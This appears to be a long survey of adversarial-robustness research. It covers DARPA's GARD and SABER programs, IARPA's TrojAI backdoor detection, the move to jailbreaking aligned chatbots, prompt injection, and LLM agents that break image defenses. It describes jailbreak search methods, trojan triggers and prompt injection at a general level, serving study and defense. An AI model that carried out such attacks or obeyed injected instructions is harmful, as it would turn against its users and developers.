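The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said some of the tools had gone to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Defense Department. He called GARD's defenses "state-of-the-art" but gave no scores to compare with the 2019 targets.

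DARPA hoped that IBM and Two Six would keep the public tools going. ART has done fairly well. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* counted 27,716 downloads, including automated ones, in 30 days in mid-2026. But the newest version was still 1.20.1, from July 2025, and OpenTrain AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* dates the last change to IBM's code to December 2025. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a security flaw, recorded in 2026, that affects every version through 1.20.1. One component loads model files without a standard safety setting, so a malicious file can run its own code on the tester's computer.

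Development of Armory has nearly stopped. Two Six replaced the original with a more flexible version, armory-library, in 2023. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, a record from the summer of 2025, shows that the last release was in June 2024 and that three people had made all 73 code changes in the preceding year. It also lists 61 downloads in a month and about 35 contributors over the life of the project. ART existed before GARD and had users outside it, whereas Armory mainly served GARD's own evaluations, which probably explains the difference.

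### SABER attacks real vehicles

DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) in January 2025 and invited bids that March. It argued in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI models in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the models' inner workings, and that nobody knew how well the same attacks would work in a military operation. SABER therefore pays for a red team, a group authorized to act as the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years.

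*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, by the program's manager, Bastian (2025), describes two planned nine-month exercises. In one, a ground vehicle drives itself across rough terrain while the red team tries to slow it down. In the other, a drone attempts a reconnaissance or strike mission without a human pilot. The red team can combine physical tricks such as camouflage with adversarial examples, computer intrusion and electronic warfare, but an attack counts only if it makes the AI fail. For example, the red team could break into the vehicle's computer to corrupt the camera feed so that the vehicle misjudges the ground ahead, but not to disable its brakes, which would be an ordinary cyberattack.

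Bastian's score for the red team is

R = 1/(θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. If the red team slows a vehicle from its normal average of 20 km/h to 8 km/h, P is 0.4. If T and C are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is then about 2.1.

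The plan is to raise R by 40% over the nine months, in this case to 3.0. The red team could do that by stopping the vehicle completely, or by leaving it at 8 km/h and reducing both T and C to 0.3. Counting time and cost makes sense for a military tester, because an enemy is more likely to use a quick, cheap attack. But a higher R does not necessarily mean that the team has found a more damaging weakness, and R does not measure whether anyone has fixed the weaknesses the team found.

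SABER reverses several of GARD's rules. It requires military systems and new attacks, both of which GARD excluded. All GARD research was public, while Bastian's plan has separate tiers for classified and otherwise restricted work, so much of SABER's work may never be published. SABER's subject is still close to GARD's. Bastian limited the program to discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect things rather than generate text or pictures, and his slides cite the stop-sign paper by Eykholt and colleagues. The slides also include a picture from ART's documentation, though Bastian argues in them that no adequate tools exist for red-teaming in the field.

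The first contracts came almost a year after the call for bids. DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million in February 2026 to develop attack techniques and tools, as Military and Aerospace Electronics reported in *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists a second award, for work in New Jersey. DARPA planned SABER to last 24 months, so if it started in early 2026, it would end around the start of 2028.

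### TrojAI moves from pictures to text

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced a program called TrojAI in the same month as GARD. TrojAI dealt with trojans, or backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone builds into a model and later sets off with a trigger. For example, an image classifier with a trojan might work normally until a particular sticker appears in the picture. IARPA wanted to inspect finished models because agencies often get models from outside and never see the training data. Work on detecting trojans began in 2020, and a 2022 extension added work on removing them.

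*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, describes two main ways to find a trojan. One is to look for statistical oddities in the model's weights, which is fast but works much worse on larger models. The other, trigger inversion, is to search for an input pattern that makes the model give one particular answer, much as an attacker searches for an adversarial example. Trigger inversion needs far more computation but was arguably more successful.

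People can't always recognize a recovered trigger. For a 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, TrojAI researchers reconstructed triggers from an ImageNet classifier with 16 known or secret trojans. A hundred people then tried to identify each trigger from eight options. They recognized a clownfish patch 92% of the time but an elephant-skin texture 5% of the time, worse than guessing. The researchers' method still had the second-highest average recognition rate in the competition.

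The program started with image classifiers and moved on to language models after Meta released LLaMA, one of the first with openly available weights, in February 2023. Detection methods that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to do substantial new work for each type of model. In a 2024 round on language models, the four best detectors separated clean models from trojaned ones perfectly. Researchers then tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst result was no better than chance.

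Some clean models had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which detectors mistook for trojans. An attacker can exploit an accidental shortcut in much the same way as a planted one, so there is no clear distinction between an attack and a badly trained model. Reese and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet remove a trojan completely and be sure that it is gone. They called large language models a "security crisis" because the number of possible triggers in text makes the older detection methods impractical.

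### Did public money leave?

The budget figures alone don't show a retreat. GARD's funding fell from $10 million to zero because its fixed term ended, and Draper had described that end date in advance as DARPA's normal practice. The same fiscal 2025 budget request included $310 million for AI Forward, a broader DARPA effort on trustworthy AI. The $3.9 million for BAE Systems is one contract, so comparing it with a full year of GARD funding would be a poor way to judge total spending.

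DARPA also funded related work outside GARD, under a heading that did not mention adversarial examples. Its *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists another program, Assured Autonomy, at $15.7 million for fiscal 2018, $17.5 million for 2019 and a requested $25.6 million for 2020. The program aimed to guarantee the safety of autonomous systems that learn. Its plans for 2020 included formal verification, which is related to work on certificates, and monitors to detect distribution shift.

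The change of purpose is much clearer, because DARPA wrote it into the two solicitations. In 2019 it asked for defenses that would work in general, and in 2025 it asked how much damage an attacker could do to particular machines. General defenses may have proved too hard. GARD's managers never said so, but Draper's remarks about theory and the lack of a perfect defense suggest this. The military may also have been closer to fielding such machines and needed to know their weaknesses whether or not a defense existed. Both reasons could be true, but DARPA's public statements about SABER support the second more directly.

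The difference between GARD and SABER may matter more to academic researchers than the funding totals. Universities did most of GARD's work and could publish all of it. SABER's plan has room for university-affiliated research centers, but it gives the main roles to industry, national laboratories and military operators, and some of the work is secret. In 2019, GARD was an obvious program for a professor with an idea for a more robust image classifier to apply to, and SABER does not replace it. GARD, SABER and TrojAI are all defense or intelligence programs, and civilian science agencies may have made different choices.

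## 2022 to 2025: attention moves to language models

Researchers turned to language models before defense funding shifted. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most signs of the turn date from 2023. That year, the NeurIPS workshop on distribution shift took up foundation models, TrojAI began moving to text, and several people known for work on image classifiers published attacks on chatbots. By early 2025, Rando and colleagues were describing the shift as complete. The number of papers on adversarial examples does not appear to have fallen, but a growing share of them do not involve images.

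### A stalled benchmark and a new audience

Progress on the standard image problem had slowed well before attention moved to language models. The CIFAR-10 record of March 2021 beat the previous one by less than a point. In a 2023 lecture, *Adversarial Prompting*, Eric Wong put the heading "Core Research: Saturated?" on a slide about RobustBench. Wong had worked on the subject for years and co-wrote the 2020 study of robust overfitting. The rest of the lecture was about prompts, the text people type into generative models.

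"Saturated" is best read as meaning that another year of work on the same benchmark was likely to yield very little. It cannot have meant that the benchmark was solved, since the best networks still failed on about a third of attacked images.

Chatbots were cheap to attack. Wong estimated that 5,000 test prompts of 75 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) would cost $0.75 with ChatGPT, or $15 to $20 with GPT-4, so a university group that could never have trained such a model could still study its failures. Once LLaMA's weights were public, researchers could also look inside a fairly strong model and compute gradients through it.

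Developers of commercial language models also acted on this work. According to Rando and colleagues, they often patch their models as soon as someone reports a new attack. Nobody had depended on a CIFAR-10 classifier the way people depended on these models, and Gilmer and colleagues had complained in 2018 that they could find no real attacker who was limited to tiny changes to an image. Chatbots did have real attackers, because ordinary users tried to get around their rules.

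Researchers moved to language models within about a year of ChatGPT's release. Defenses had been failing since 2017 and leaderboard gains had slowed by 2021, but until then most had kept working on image-classifier robustness. This timing suggests that the new models influenced the move more than frustration with the old problem did.

### The first tests of aligned chatbots

Attacks on text are older than attacks on deep image classifiers. Wong pointed to work from 2004 and 2005 on spam filters, which let a message through if the sender added innocent words to it. The new target in 2023 was an aligned model, one that its developer has trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. An input that gets past this training is called a jailbreak.

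*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, was one of two papers from the summer of 2023 that strongly influenced the research that followed. It tested whether a model's refusals hold up against someone trying to defeat them. The automated text attacks of the time mostly failed. But they also failed on test cases the researchers had built so that a successful input was known to exist, so their failures were weak evidence that the models were robust. Image researchers had already learned from gradient masking that an attack can fail even when a model is vulnerable. Chatbots that also accept images were much easier to attack, because the attacker can adjust pixel values smoothly, as with an image classifier.

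A month later Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They showed that an automated search on open models could find text that got the models to comply with many requests they would otherwise refuse. The same text often worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had no access to. Szegedy and colleagues had observed this kind of transfer between image classifiers ten years earlier.

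The author lists include researchers who had earlier worked on robustness and distribution shift. Carlini's co-authors included Florian Tramèr; Pang Wei Koh, who had led WILDS; and Ludwig Schmidt, who had studied how much data robust training needs. Zico Kolter had helped prove the exact guarantee for randomized smoothing.

Automated search is harder in text than in images. The small gradient steps that work on pixels have no direct equivalent in text, because words are discrete. Wong put the number of possible tokens at about 40,000, which gives about 10²³ possible five-token sequences.

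The lecture also shows how hard it was to define what counts as an attack. In one of Wong's examples, the attacker adds a few words to "a picture of a mountain" so that an image generator draws a dog. The easiest solution is trivial: add the word "dog" several times. Wong's group therefore banned any word that produces dogs on its own. That rule is reasonable, but each new goal needs its own rule, whereas the 8/255 limit on pixel changes can be applied to every image.

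### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

In 2025, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr made a general argument from this kind of difficulty. Although all four were working on language models themselves, they warned that another decade of research on attacks and defenses might produce no meaningful progress, because the new problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the old ones.

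Success is harder to define for a jailbreak than for an image attack, which succeeds if the label is wrong. A jailbreak has to produce a harmful answer, and harm has no formal definition. People without special training also find it hard to judge whether a set of dangerous instructions would work.

Limits on the attacker are also harder to justify for language models. Image researchers had to limit changes to keep the picture recognizable, because a classifier is right to answer "dog" if the attacker has turned a photograph of a cat into one of a dog. For a chatbot, some outputs are unacceptable whatever the user typed, so there is no original input that the attack must stay close to. Most researchers therefore let the attacker write anything, and many also let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. Such attacks would have been pointless against image classifiers, because anyone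 who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate.

A third difficulty is deciding what counts as the data. Some researchers study whether an attacker can tell that a model was trained on a particular text, or whether a developer can remove that text's influence from the model. With CIFAR-10, they could retrain the network without one image and compare the two versions. But a language model trained on reviews and fan discussions may be able to summarize the plot of Harry Potter even if the books weren't in its training data, so it is unclear what removing "the data" would mean.

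These problems are harder to solve for language models because the main defenses for image classifiers relied on a known limit on how an attacker could change the input. Adversarial training needs a strong automatic attack to train against, and a robustness certificate needs a fixed set of inputs to cover. Rando and colleagues describe the available methods of searching for text attacks as close to random, and report that human experts still found better attacks than automated methods did. Defenders mostly train models against known attacks, add filters around the model, or randomly alter the prompt. Later tests showed that some of these defenses were weaker than their original evaluations had suggested.

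Evaluation may be the most serious of the three problems, since without reliable evaluation researchers can't tell whether the other two are improving. Researchers usually use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack may also cause the judge to misclassify the answer. A defense that filters answers with the same judge used to score the test will get a perfect score even if the judge misses harmful answers. It is just as hard to measure how much usefulness a defense removes. A chatbot that refuses every request is perfectly safe, and no single figure measures its lost usefulness the way clean accuracy does for image classifiers.

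Rando and colleagues checked six research areas against seven such difficulties. They found all seven in work on poisoned training data, three in work on detecting whether a text was in the training set, and six in work on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The argument seems weaker for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because whether an agent sent an email it should not have sent is a question of fact, and they acknowledge that researchers can measure this kind of success directly. The remaining obstacle is building test environments realistic enough for the results to matter, which is expensive but not a problem of definition.

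### Four replies

Rando and colleagues themselves record the most important objection, which is that the field is at last studying real problems. Researchers always knew that small pixel changes were a simplification. They could have invented an equally simplified problem for chatbots, for instance by allowing the attacker to add only a fixed number of words, but they mostly chose not to. On this view, the problems seem harder only because researchers have stopped avoiding the hard part.

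A demonstration that a widely used chatbot will help with something dangerous is useful to its developer, even if nobody can quantify the danger. But the history of image defenses also shows the value of a fixed limit on how much an attacker can change an image. The limit helped researchers catch mistakes, although it did not lead to a solution. Croce and Hein could expose overstated results because everyone agreed on what the attacker could do. Without such agreement, a comparable overstatement about a chatbot is much easier to miss.

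A second reply is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than misclassification. Whether "guacamole" is the right label depends on the image, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. They are also wary of defenses that monitor a model's internal activity for signs of trouble, because similar detectors for adversarial images failed once attackers took them into account.

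Other researchers think it may be enough to surround the model with filters and keep the details private. This protects users, but it also keeps outsiders from testing the whole system properly. Serious breaches have occurred in other areas of security after companies kept researchers out.

The last reply is that newer models are already harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true for typical attacks, but they saw little improvement against the best attacks, which still got harmful answers from most models. Whether typical or best attacks matter more depends on the harm, because a rare success is tolerable if it produces an insult but much less so if it produces help with a weapon.

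Their advice follows from the first objection. A paper's writers should say whether they aim to expose a real security problem or to improve scientific understanding. Work on security can be imprecise if the danger is clear and immediate. Work on understanding should pick a narrow problem with a formal definition, as image researchers did. The two add that a field unable to solve its carefully limited problems has "little hope" with the fuzzier ones. That last claim is open to question, because engineers often make a system safe enough without solving the general problem behind it. But it does explain why people so closely identified with breaking image defenses did not want the field to forget those defenses.

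### Counting the papers

Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples for years, filtering the candidates by hand. The list covers preprints on any kind of data, including images, sound, text and malware. When updates stopped in September 2025, it had 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A security group at Waseda, in Tokyo, then took over the job, using a program to do it.

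The Waseda University group trained the program on Carlini's entries. The program scores each new preprint by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere, and the group lists every paper that scores at least 40%. In a test on papers held back from training, it ranked a listed paper above an unlisted one 99.8% of the time.

From September 15, 2025 to September 1, 2026 the program added 2,806 papers, about 800 of them before the end of 2025. The monthly counts for 2026 were:

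| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 | 231 | 248 | 241 | 341 | 295 | 220 | 226 |

That is about 244 a month over the whole period. The RobustBench team counted a little over 3,000 papers in 2020. If that figure is comparable with Carlini's, the list grew by roughly 180 papers a month over the next five years. Some of the later increase could come from replacing a person with a program, but a collapse would still be visible in these numbers, and they don't show one.

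The totals do not show what the papers are about. Sorting the 226 titles from August 2026 by subject gives a rough answer:

| Papers, by the program's score | Language models and other text | Images and video | Vision and language combined | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 highest | 5 | 14 | 10 | 21 |
| Middle 126 | 55 | 20 | 11 | 40 |
| 50 lowest | 28 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| All 226 | 88 | 40 | 21 | 77 |

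About twice as many papers are on language as on images. The third column includes papers on robots that take spoken or written commands and act on what a camera sees. The last column includes many papers on network intrusion, malware, speech and graphs, as well as papers whose titles don't name a type of data. Papers on adversarial training often have such titles and usually test on images, so the count of 40 for images is probably too low. Another reader would also classify some titles differently, so a difference of five or ten papers in any column would not be meaningful.

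The scores give some evidence of how the subject has changed. The program learned its vocabulary from a list that goes back to the image years, and it gives its highest scores to papers that resemble the old ones. Papers on language models cluster near the cutoff, and more presumably fall just below it, so the list probably understates the amount of work on attacking language models. The cutoff also admits some unrelated papers, such as one from August, scored at 40%, about dividing resources in a mathematical game.

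One month's titles show only what share of papers were about images, so they can't show whether image work has shrunk. Answering that would require sorting titles from other months in the same way, such as August 2020 and August 2022. The counts also give a student's first preprint the same weight as a paper that changes the field, and they leave out work that companies never publish.

### Who moved and who stayed

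Some researchers took up language models while continuing to work on image robustness. Nicholas Carlini is one example. His ML Anthology page, *Carlini, Nicholas*, lists 2025 papers on making language models less toxic and on manipulating the public votes that rank chatbots. It also lists a paper on image changes meant to stop AI systems from copying an artist's style, and one on AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI can break defenses against adversarial examples on its own. Gwern Branwen's bibliography, the *‘adversarial examples (AI)’ directory*, includes a 2024 paper in which Carlini broke an image defense called Sabre.

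Kolter's path looks more like a full change of subject. A large public prompt-injection competition followed the 2023 paper on chatbots, and Kolter and many colleagues published the results in March 2026. Maksym Andriushchenko, who helped build RobustBench, has made the same change. *Claudini* (2026), one of Andriushchenko's papers on Waseda University's list, reports that an automated research system found algorithms for attacking language models that outperform all earlier ones. If such results continue, the claim that people find stronger attacks than machines will soon be false.

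Francesco Croce, who created AutoAttack with Matthias Hein, has worked on both images and language models. He and Andriushchenko worked together on jailbreaks in 2024, as did several others from the RobustBench team. In February 2026 Croce returned to images with a paper on the components that convert them into tokens for larger models.

Other researchers stayed in the field. Battista Biggio published a study of attacks on classifiers in 2013, the same year Szegedy and colleagues published theirs. In June 2026 he published a paper on Android malware detectors, and in July a new set of attacks for testing robustness. Evan Shelhamer, one of the creators of Tent, was still studying how models adapt to unfamiliar data in June 2026.

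These six are a poor sample. All were already prominent, which gave them more freedom to change subject than most researchers have, and a prominent researcher's move is easier to notice than a decision to stay. The Waseda list has the opposite bias, because it leaves out anyone who gave up adversarial examples entirely. A better test of the field's health is whether new researchers replace those who leave, which would require following the several hundred less famous people who appear on the list every month.

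## 2023 to 2026: adversarial training and the robustness leaderboard

Researchers who stayed with images have slowly raised the score on the standard problem, CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The record was 66.6% in March 2021. In April 2026 the top score on RobustBench, the public leaderboard, was 73.71%, for a network from 2024. Researchers have published higher scores since then, but not on the leaderboard.

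### Training on generated images

Much of the gain came from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Zekai Wang, Tianyu Pang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model to make 50 million images resembling CIFAR-10's, a thousand times as many as in the real training set. Their best network reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, where the best earlier network had reached 36.9%.

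The generated images help mainly by reducing repetition, even though the generator was trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier. A long training run uses about 100 million images. With real images alone, each one would be repeated 2,000 times and the network would start to memorize them, which causes robust overfitting. With 50 million generated images, each one appears only about twice.

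Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same network on different mixtures of real and generated images. With only real images, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under forty-step PGD. Replacing a tenth of the real images with generated ones raised these figures to 88.9% and 62.6%, and replacing nine-tenths raised them to 94.4% and 73.8%. With only generated images, the network did almost as well. This type of network overfits easily, so other designs probably gain less.

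### What more computing can buy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far this approach could go. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, then fitted a formula to the results:

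loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. B and E depend on how realistic the generated images are.

Training takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is counted in images. The usual estimate for a language model is 6 · N · D, with D counted in tokens. The image figure is higher because these networks reuse each weight at many positions in the picture, and because attacking every training image makes each step take about nine times as much computation.

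According to the formula, Zekai Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a network with less than a third as many weights on more images, and it reached 71.59%. With more compute and 300 million generated images, they reached 73.71%, still the top result on RobustBench, with 93.68% clean accuracy.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfectly realistic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 25,000 top graphics chips running for 3,000 years. The paper's best run used a little over 10²¹, roughly a billionth of that. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong by a large factor, but scale alone would be a practical solution only if the estimate were too high by a factor of many thousands.

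### Attacked images that people misread

Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network got wrong. The three people correctly labeled about 64% of them. If they would have labeled all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the formula's ceiling.

The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labeled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images no longer showed the labeled object. Some had become too ambiguous to identify. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the raters agreed on the same wrong answer, because the attack had turned the image into a recognizable picture of something else.

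An attack on a very robust network can therefore change the true label of a 32-by-32-pixel image even within a budget of 8/255. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. But a corrected benchmark would be awkward to run, because the attack tailors each image to the network under test, so people would have to check the images again for every new entry.

The study is small, and all three participants knew its purpose. They also misclassified some of the images before the attack, so the attack does not explain the whole gap between 90% and 100%. Still, the result bears on the 2018 exchange about "weird squiggles" between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. People also make some of the errors that remain after heavy adversarial training, which favors Christiano. But people could still recognize the other 1,902 images, 19% of the test set, and the scaling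 estimates suggest that more capacity is unlikely to fix those errors soon.

### MeanSparse and the adapted attack

In *MeanSparse* (June 2024), Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues proposed a low-compute way to improve networks that had already gone through adversarial training. Their method adds a filter to the network's activation functions that removes small variations around a feature's average value. If a feature averages 2.0 and the filter's threshold is 0.3, a value of 2.2 becomes 2.0, while a value of 2.8 passes through unchanged. The filter removes small changes made by an attacker and hardly reduces clean accuracy.

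The filter also resembles the rounding defenses that failed in 2018, because the gradient is zero wherever it replaces a value with the average. The same remedy works, which is to compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing. RobustBench lists the results of adapting AutoAttack's two versions of PGD in this way, and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 page does the same:

| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
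|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, the record holder of late 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, Zekai Wang and colleagues | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain vanished, and the network with MeanSparse scored lower than the one without it. The small deficits in the first and third rows may mean little, because the MeanSparse versions faced an extra attack, but these figures give no evidence that the filter helps. RobustBench ranks networks by their lowest measured accuracy under any attack, so the network of Bartoldson and colleagues leads on CIFAR-10, and a network from 2023 is back in first place on CIFAR-100.

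The AutoAttack column alone gives a different answer. *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 study by Niklas Bunzel, uses only that column and names a MeanSparse network as the most robust on both datasets.

MeanSparse lost only two or three points, but Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) lost much more. Their defense, which drew on biological vision, classified an image at several noisy resolutions at once and combined the predictions from several layers of the network. Attacks on it produced changes that looked like the target object, which seemed a good sign. Later in 2024, a group that included Carlini and Tramèr found severe gradient masking in the defense, and their adaptive attacks removed most of its apparent robustness.

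Purification defenses, which use a diffusion model to clean up an image before classifying it, have had similar problems. DiffPure, one of the leading defenses of early 2023, works this way. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of testing methods, describes a 2025 study that computed the gradients through the diffusion model correctly and sampled its randomness properly. In that study, the defenses' robustness collapsed, even when they took a majority vote over several cleaned-up copies of the image.

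### Transformers and records off the leaderboard

Nearly all the top CIFAR-10 networks are WideResNets, which are convolutional networks that slide small filters across the image. On ImageNet the leaders are transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information across all the patches, much as language models do with words. Wu and colleagues suspected that transformers had lagged on CIFAR-10 only because they need more data. They trained one on the 50 million images from Zekai Wang and colleagues, and it reached 74.97% under AutoAttack with 95.76% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it reached 44.07%.

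These scores beat every entry on the two leaderboards by the stricter ranking, but neither page lists them. The network has no filter or clean-up step that would obviously mask gradients, so AutoAttack is less likely to overestimate its robustness than that of MeanSparse. Most of the gain came from long training. A smaller transformer scored 71.31%, barely beating the earlier WideResNet, when trained for the same length of time. The record run was five times as long and showed the network about 500 million images, as many as Bartoldson and colleagues used for their best result.

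Kai Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.4%, from putting a new final layer on the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. An ordinary final layer computes weighted sums of the image's features. The new one measures how far those features lie from a typical example of each class, which it builds partly from the other images in the same batch, sorted by the network's first guess. These guesses can change abruptly, which makes gradients misleading, so Kai Wang designed an attack that uses smoother substitute networks.

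Under that attack the unmodified network scored 74.1%, slightly more than under AutoAttack, so the new layer gained 2.3 points on a test its inventor designed. The layer also reduced clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. MeanSparse had seemed to gain nearly as much before someone adapted an attack to it, so an outside group needs to adapt an attack to this layer too.

The highest AutoAttack score that *VanillaBench* lists for ImageNet at a budget of 4/255 is 62.12%, for a transformer with MeanSparse. That score is probably too high as well. Kai Wang tested a MeanSparse network, possibly a different one, on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, and it scored 58.5%, against 58.3% for a leading network without the filter. Progress on ImageNet has still been substantial. DiffPure's 43% was among the better results in early 2023, and later tests suggest that even that was too high.

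### The price in clean accuracy

Robustness papers usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones, which hides how much ordinary accuracy all of them give up. *VanillaBench* compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench with models that had no adversarial training. The average losses, in percentage points of clean accuracy, were:

| Dataset and budget | Models | All, against the best ordinary model | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary model | All, against an ordinary network of similar design |
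|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 of 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 13.1 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 21.2 | 17.5 |

The last column is the fairest estimate of how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy. The best ordinary models often have newer designs and far more training data, so they would be much more accurate anyway. The estimate is still approximate, because about half of the comparisons use a related design instead of the same one.

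Robust models now sacrifice less clean accuracy than they used to. The average robust ImageNet model had 62.6% clean accuracy in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024. Developers can also recover some of the loss by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 page, a combination called MixedNUTS has 83.1% clean accuracy, compared with 75.2% for the top-ranked model, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. That makes it a much better choice for anyone who expects attacks to be rare, but a company that expects none still has little reason to use any of these models.

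### Why the entries stop in 2024

RobustBench's newest entries date from 2024 on all four tracks that *VanillaBench* covers. Neglect is probably part of the reason. At the end of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed March 31 of that year as the date of the last change to the leaderboard's code, and several of the organizers had begun studying jailbreaks by then. The leaderboard also depends on researchers submitting their models, so Wu and colleagues may be absent by choice.

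Computing cost is a weaker explanation than it first appears. By the conversion that Bartoldson and colleagues use, 10²¹ operations would take one top graphics chip about 650 hours at full speed. Real training is slower, and their whole study used more than ten times as much computing, but a well-funded university group could afford it. At the speed that Wu and colleagues report, their record run would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's chips. These costs do shut out smaller groups, and groups that can pay gain only a few points on a problem with no obvious user.

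Research on adversarial training continued in 2026. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still trains on up to 50 million generated images for CIFAR-10 and on 4 million for ImageNet. It also trains the classifier to form internal representations like the generator's. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of about five points from an add-on to a small network, ResNet-18.

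Much of this work no longer tries to beat the record. In that paper's tests on a mid-sized WideResNet, one competing add-on from 2026 scored 48.1% under AutoAttack. TRADES scored 53.1% with the same architecture in 2019. An improvement over a weak baseline can still help explain why networks fail, but it doesn't raise the best result, and readers may mistake it for progress on the problem as a whole.

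The record has also become less informative, because it covers only one kind of attack. Talluri cites a 2023 test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

### Testing defenses with AI agents

The MeanSparse correction required someone to adapt an attack to a particular defense. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could do such work. Edoardo Debenedetti, who had helped build RobustBench, co-wrote the paper.

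The researchers began with more than 600,000 papers and filtered them down to 211 distinct defenses with public code. They could get the code running for only 46 of these papers with a few hours of work on each. Most of the others needed obsolete software libraries or lacked instructions. The 46 papers yielded 51 working implementations, and the researchers added 24 tidier ones from a self-study course on breaking defenses.

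The agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the budget. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. The researchers had the agent work through four steps:

1. Get the defense to classify an image.
2. Rewrite it so that gradients can flow through every part.
3. Attack it with one gradient step.
4. Extend this to many steps, as in PGD.

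Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code, succeeded against 11 of the 51 defenses (21%). It completed the first step for 31, the second for 22 and the third for 13. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only about 13% of the real defenses. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version does not have. When a defense masked its gradients in a way that survived the second step, the agent never found the fix. Giving it a published paper that had already broken the defense made little difference.

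Those scores are from March 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that current ones would probably score higher than 21%. The task suits agents because a program can check an attack by counting the images the defense still classifies correctly. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 51 cents per defense. At a similar price, leaderboard maintainers could run an adaptive attack on every entry before ranking it.

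## 2021 to 2026: certified robustness and the verification competition

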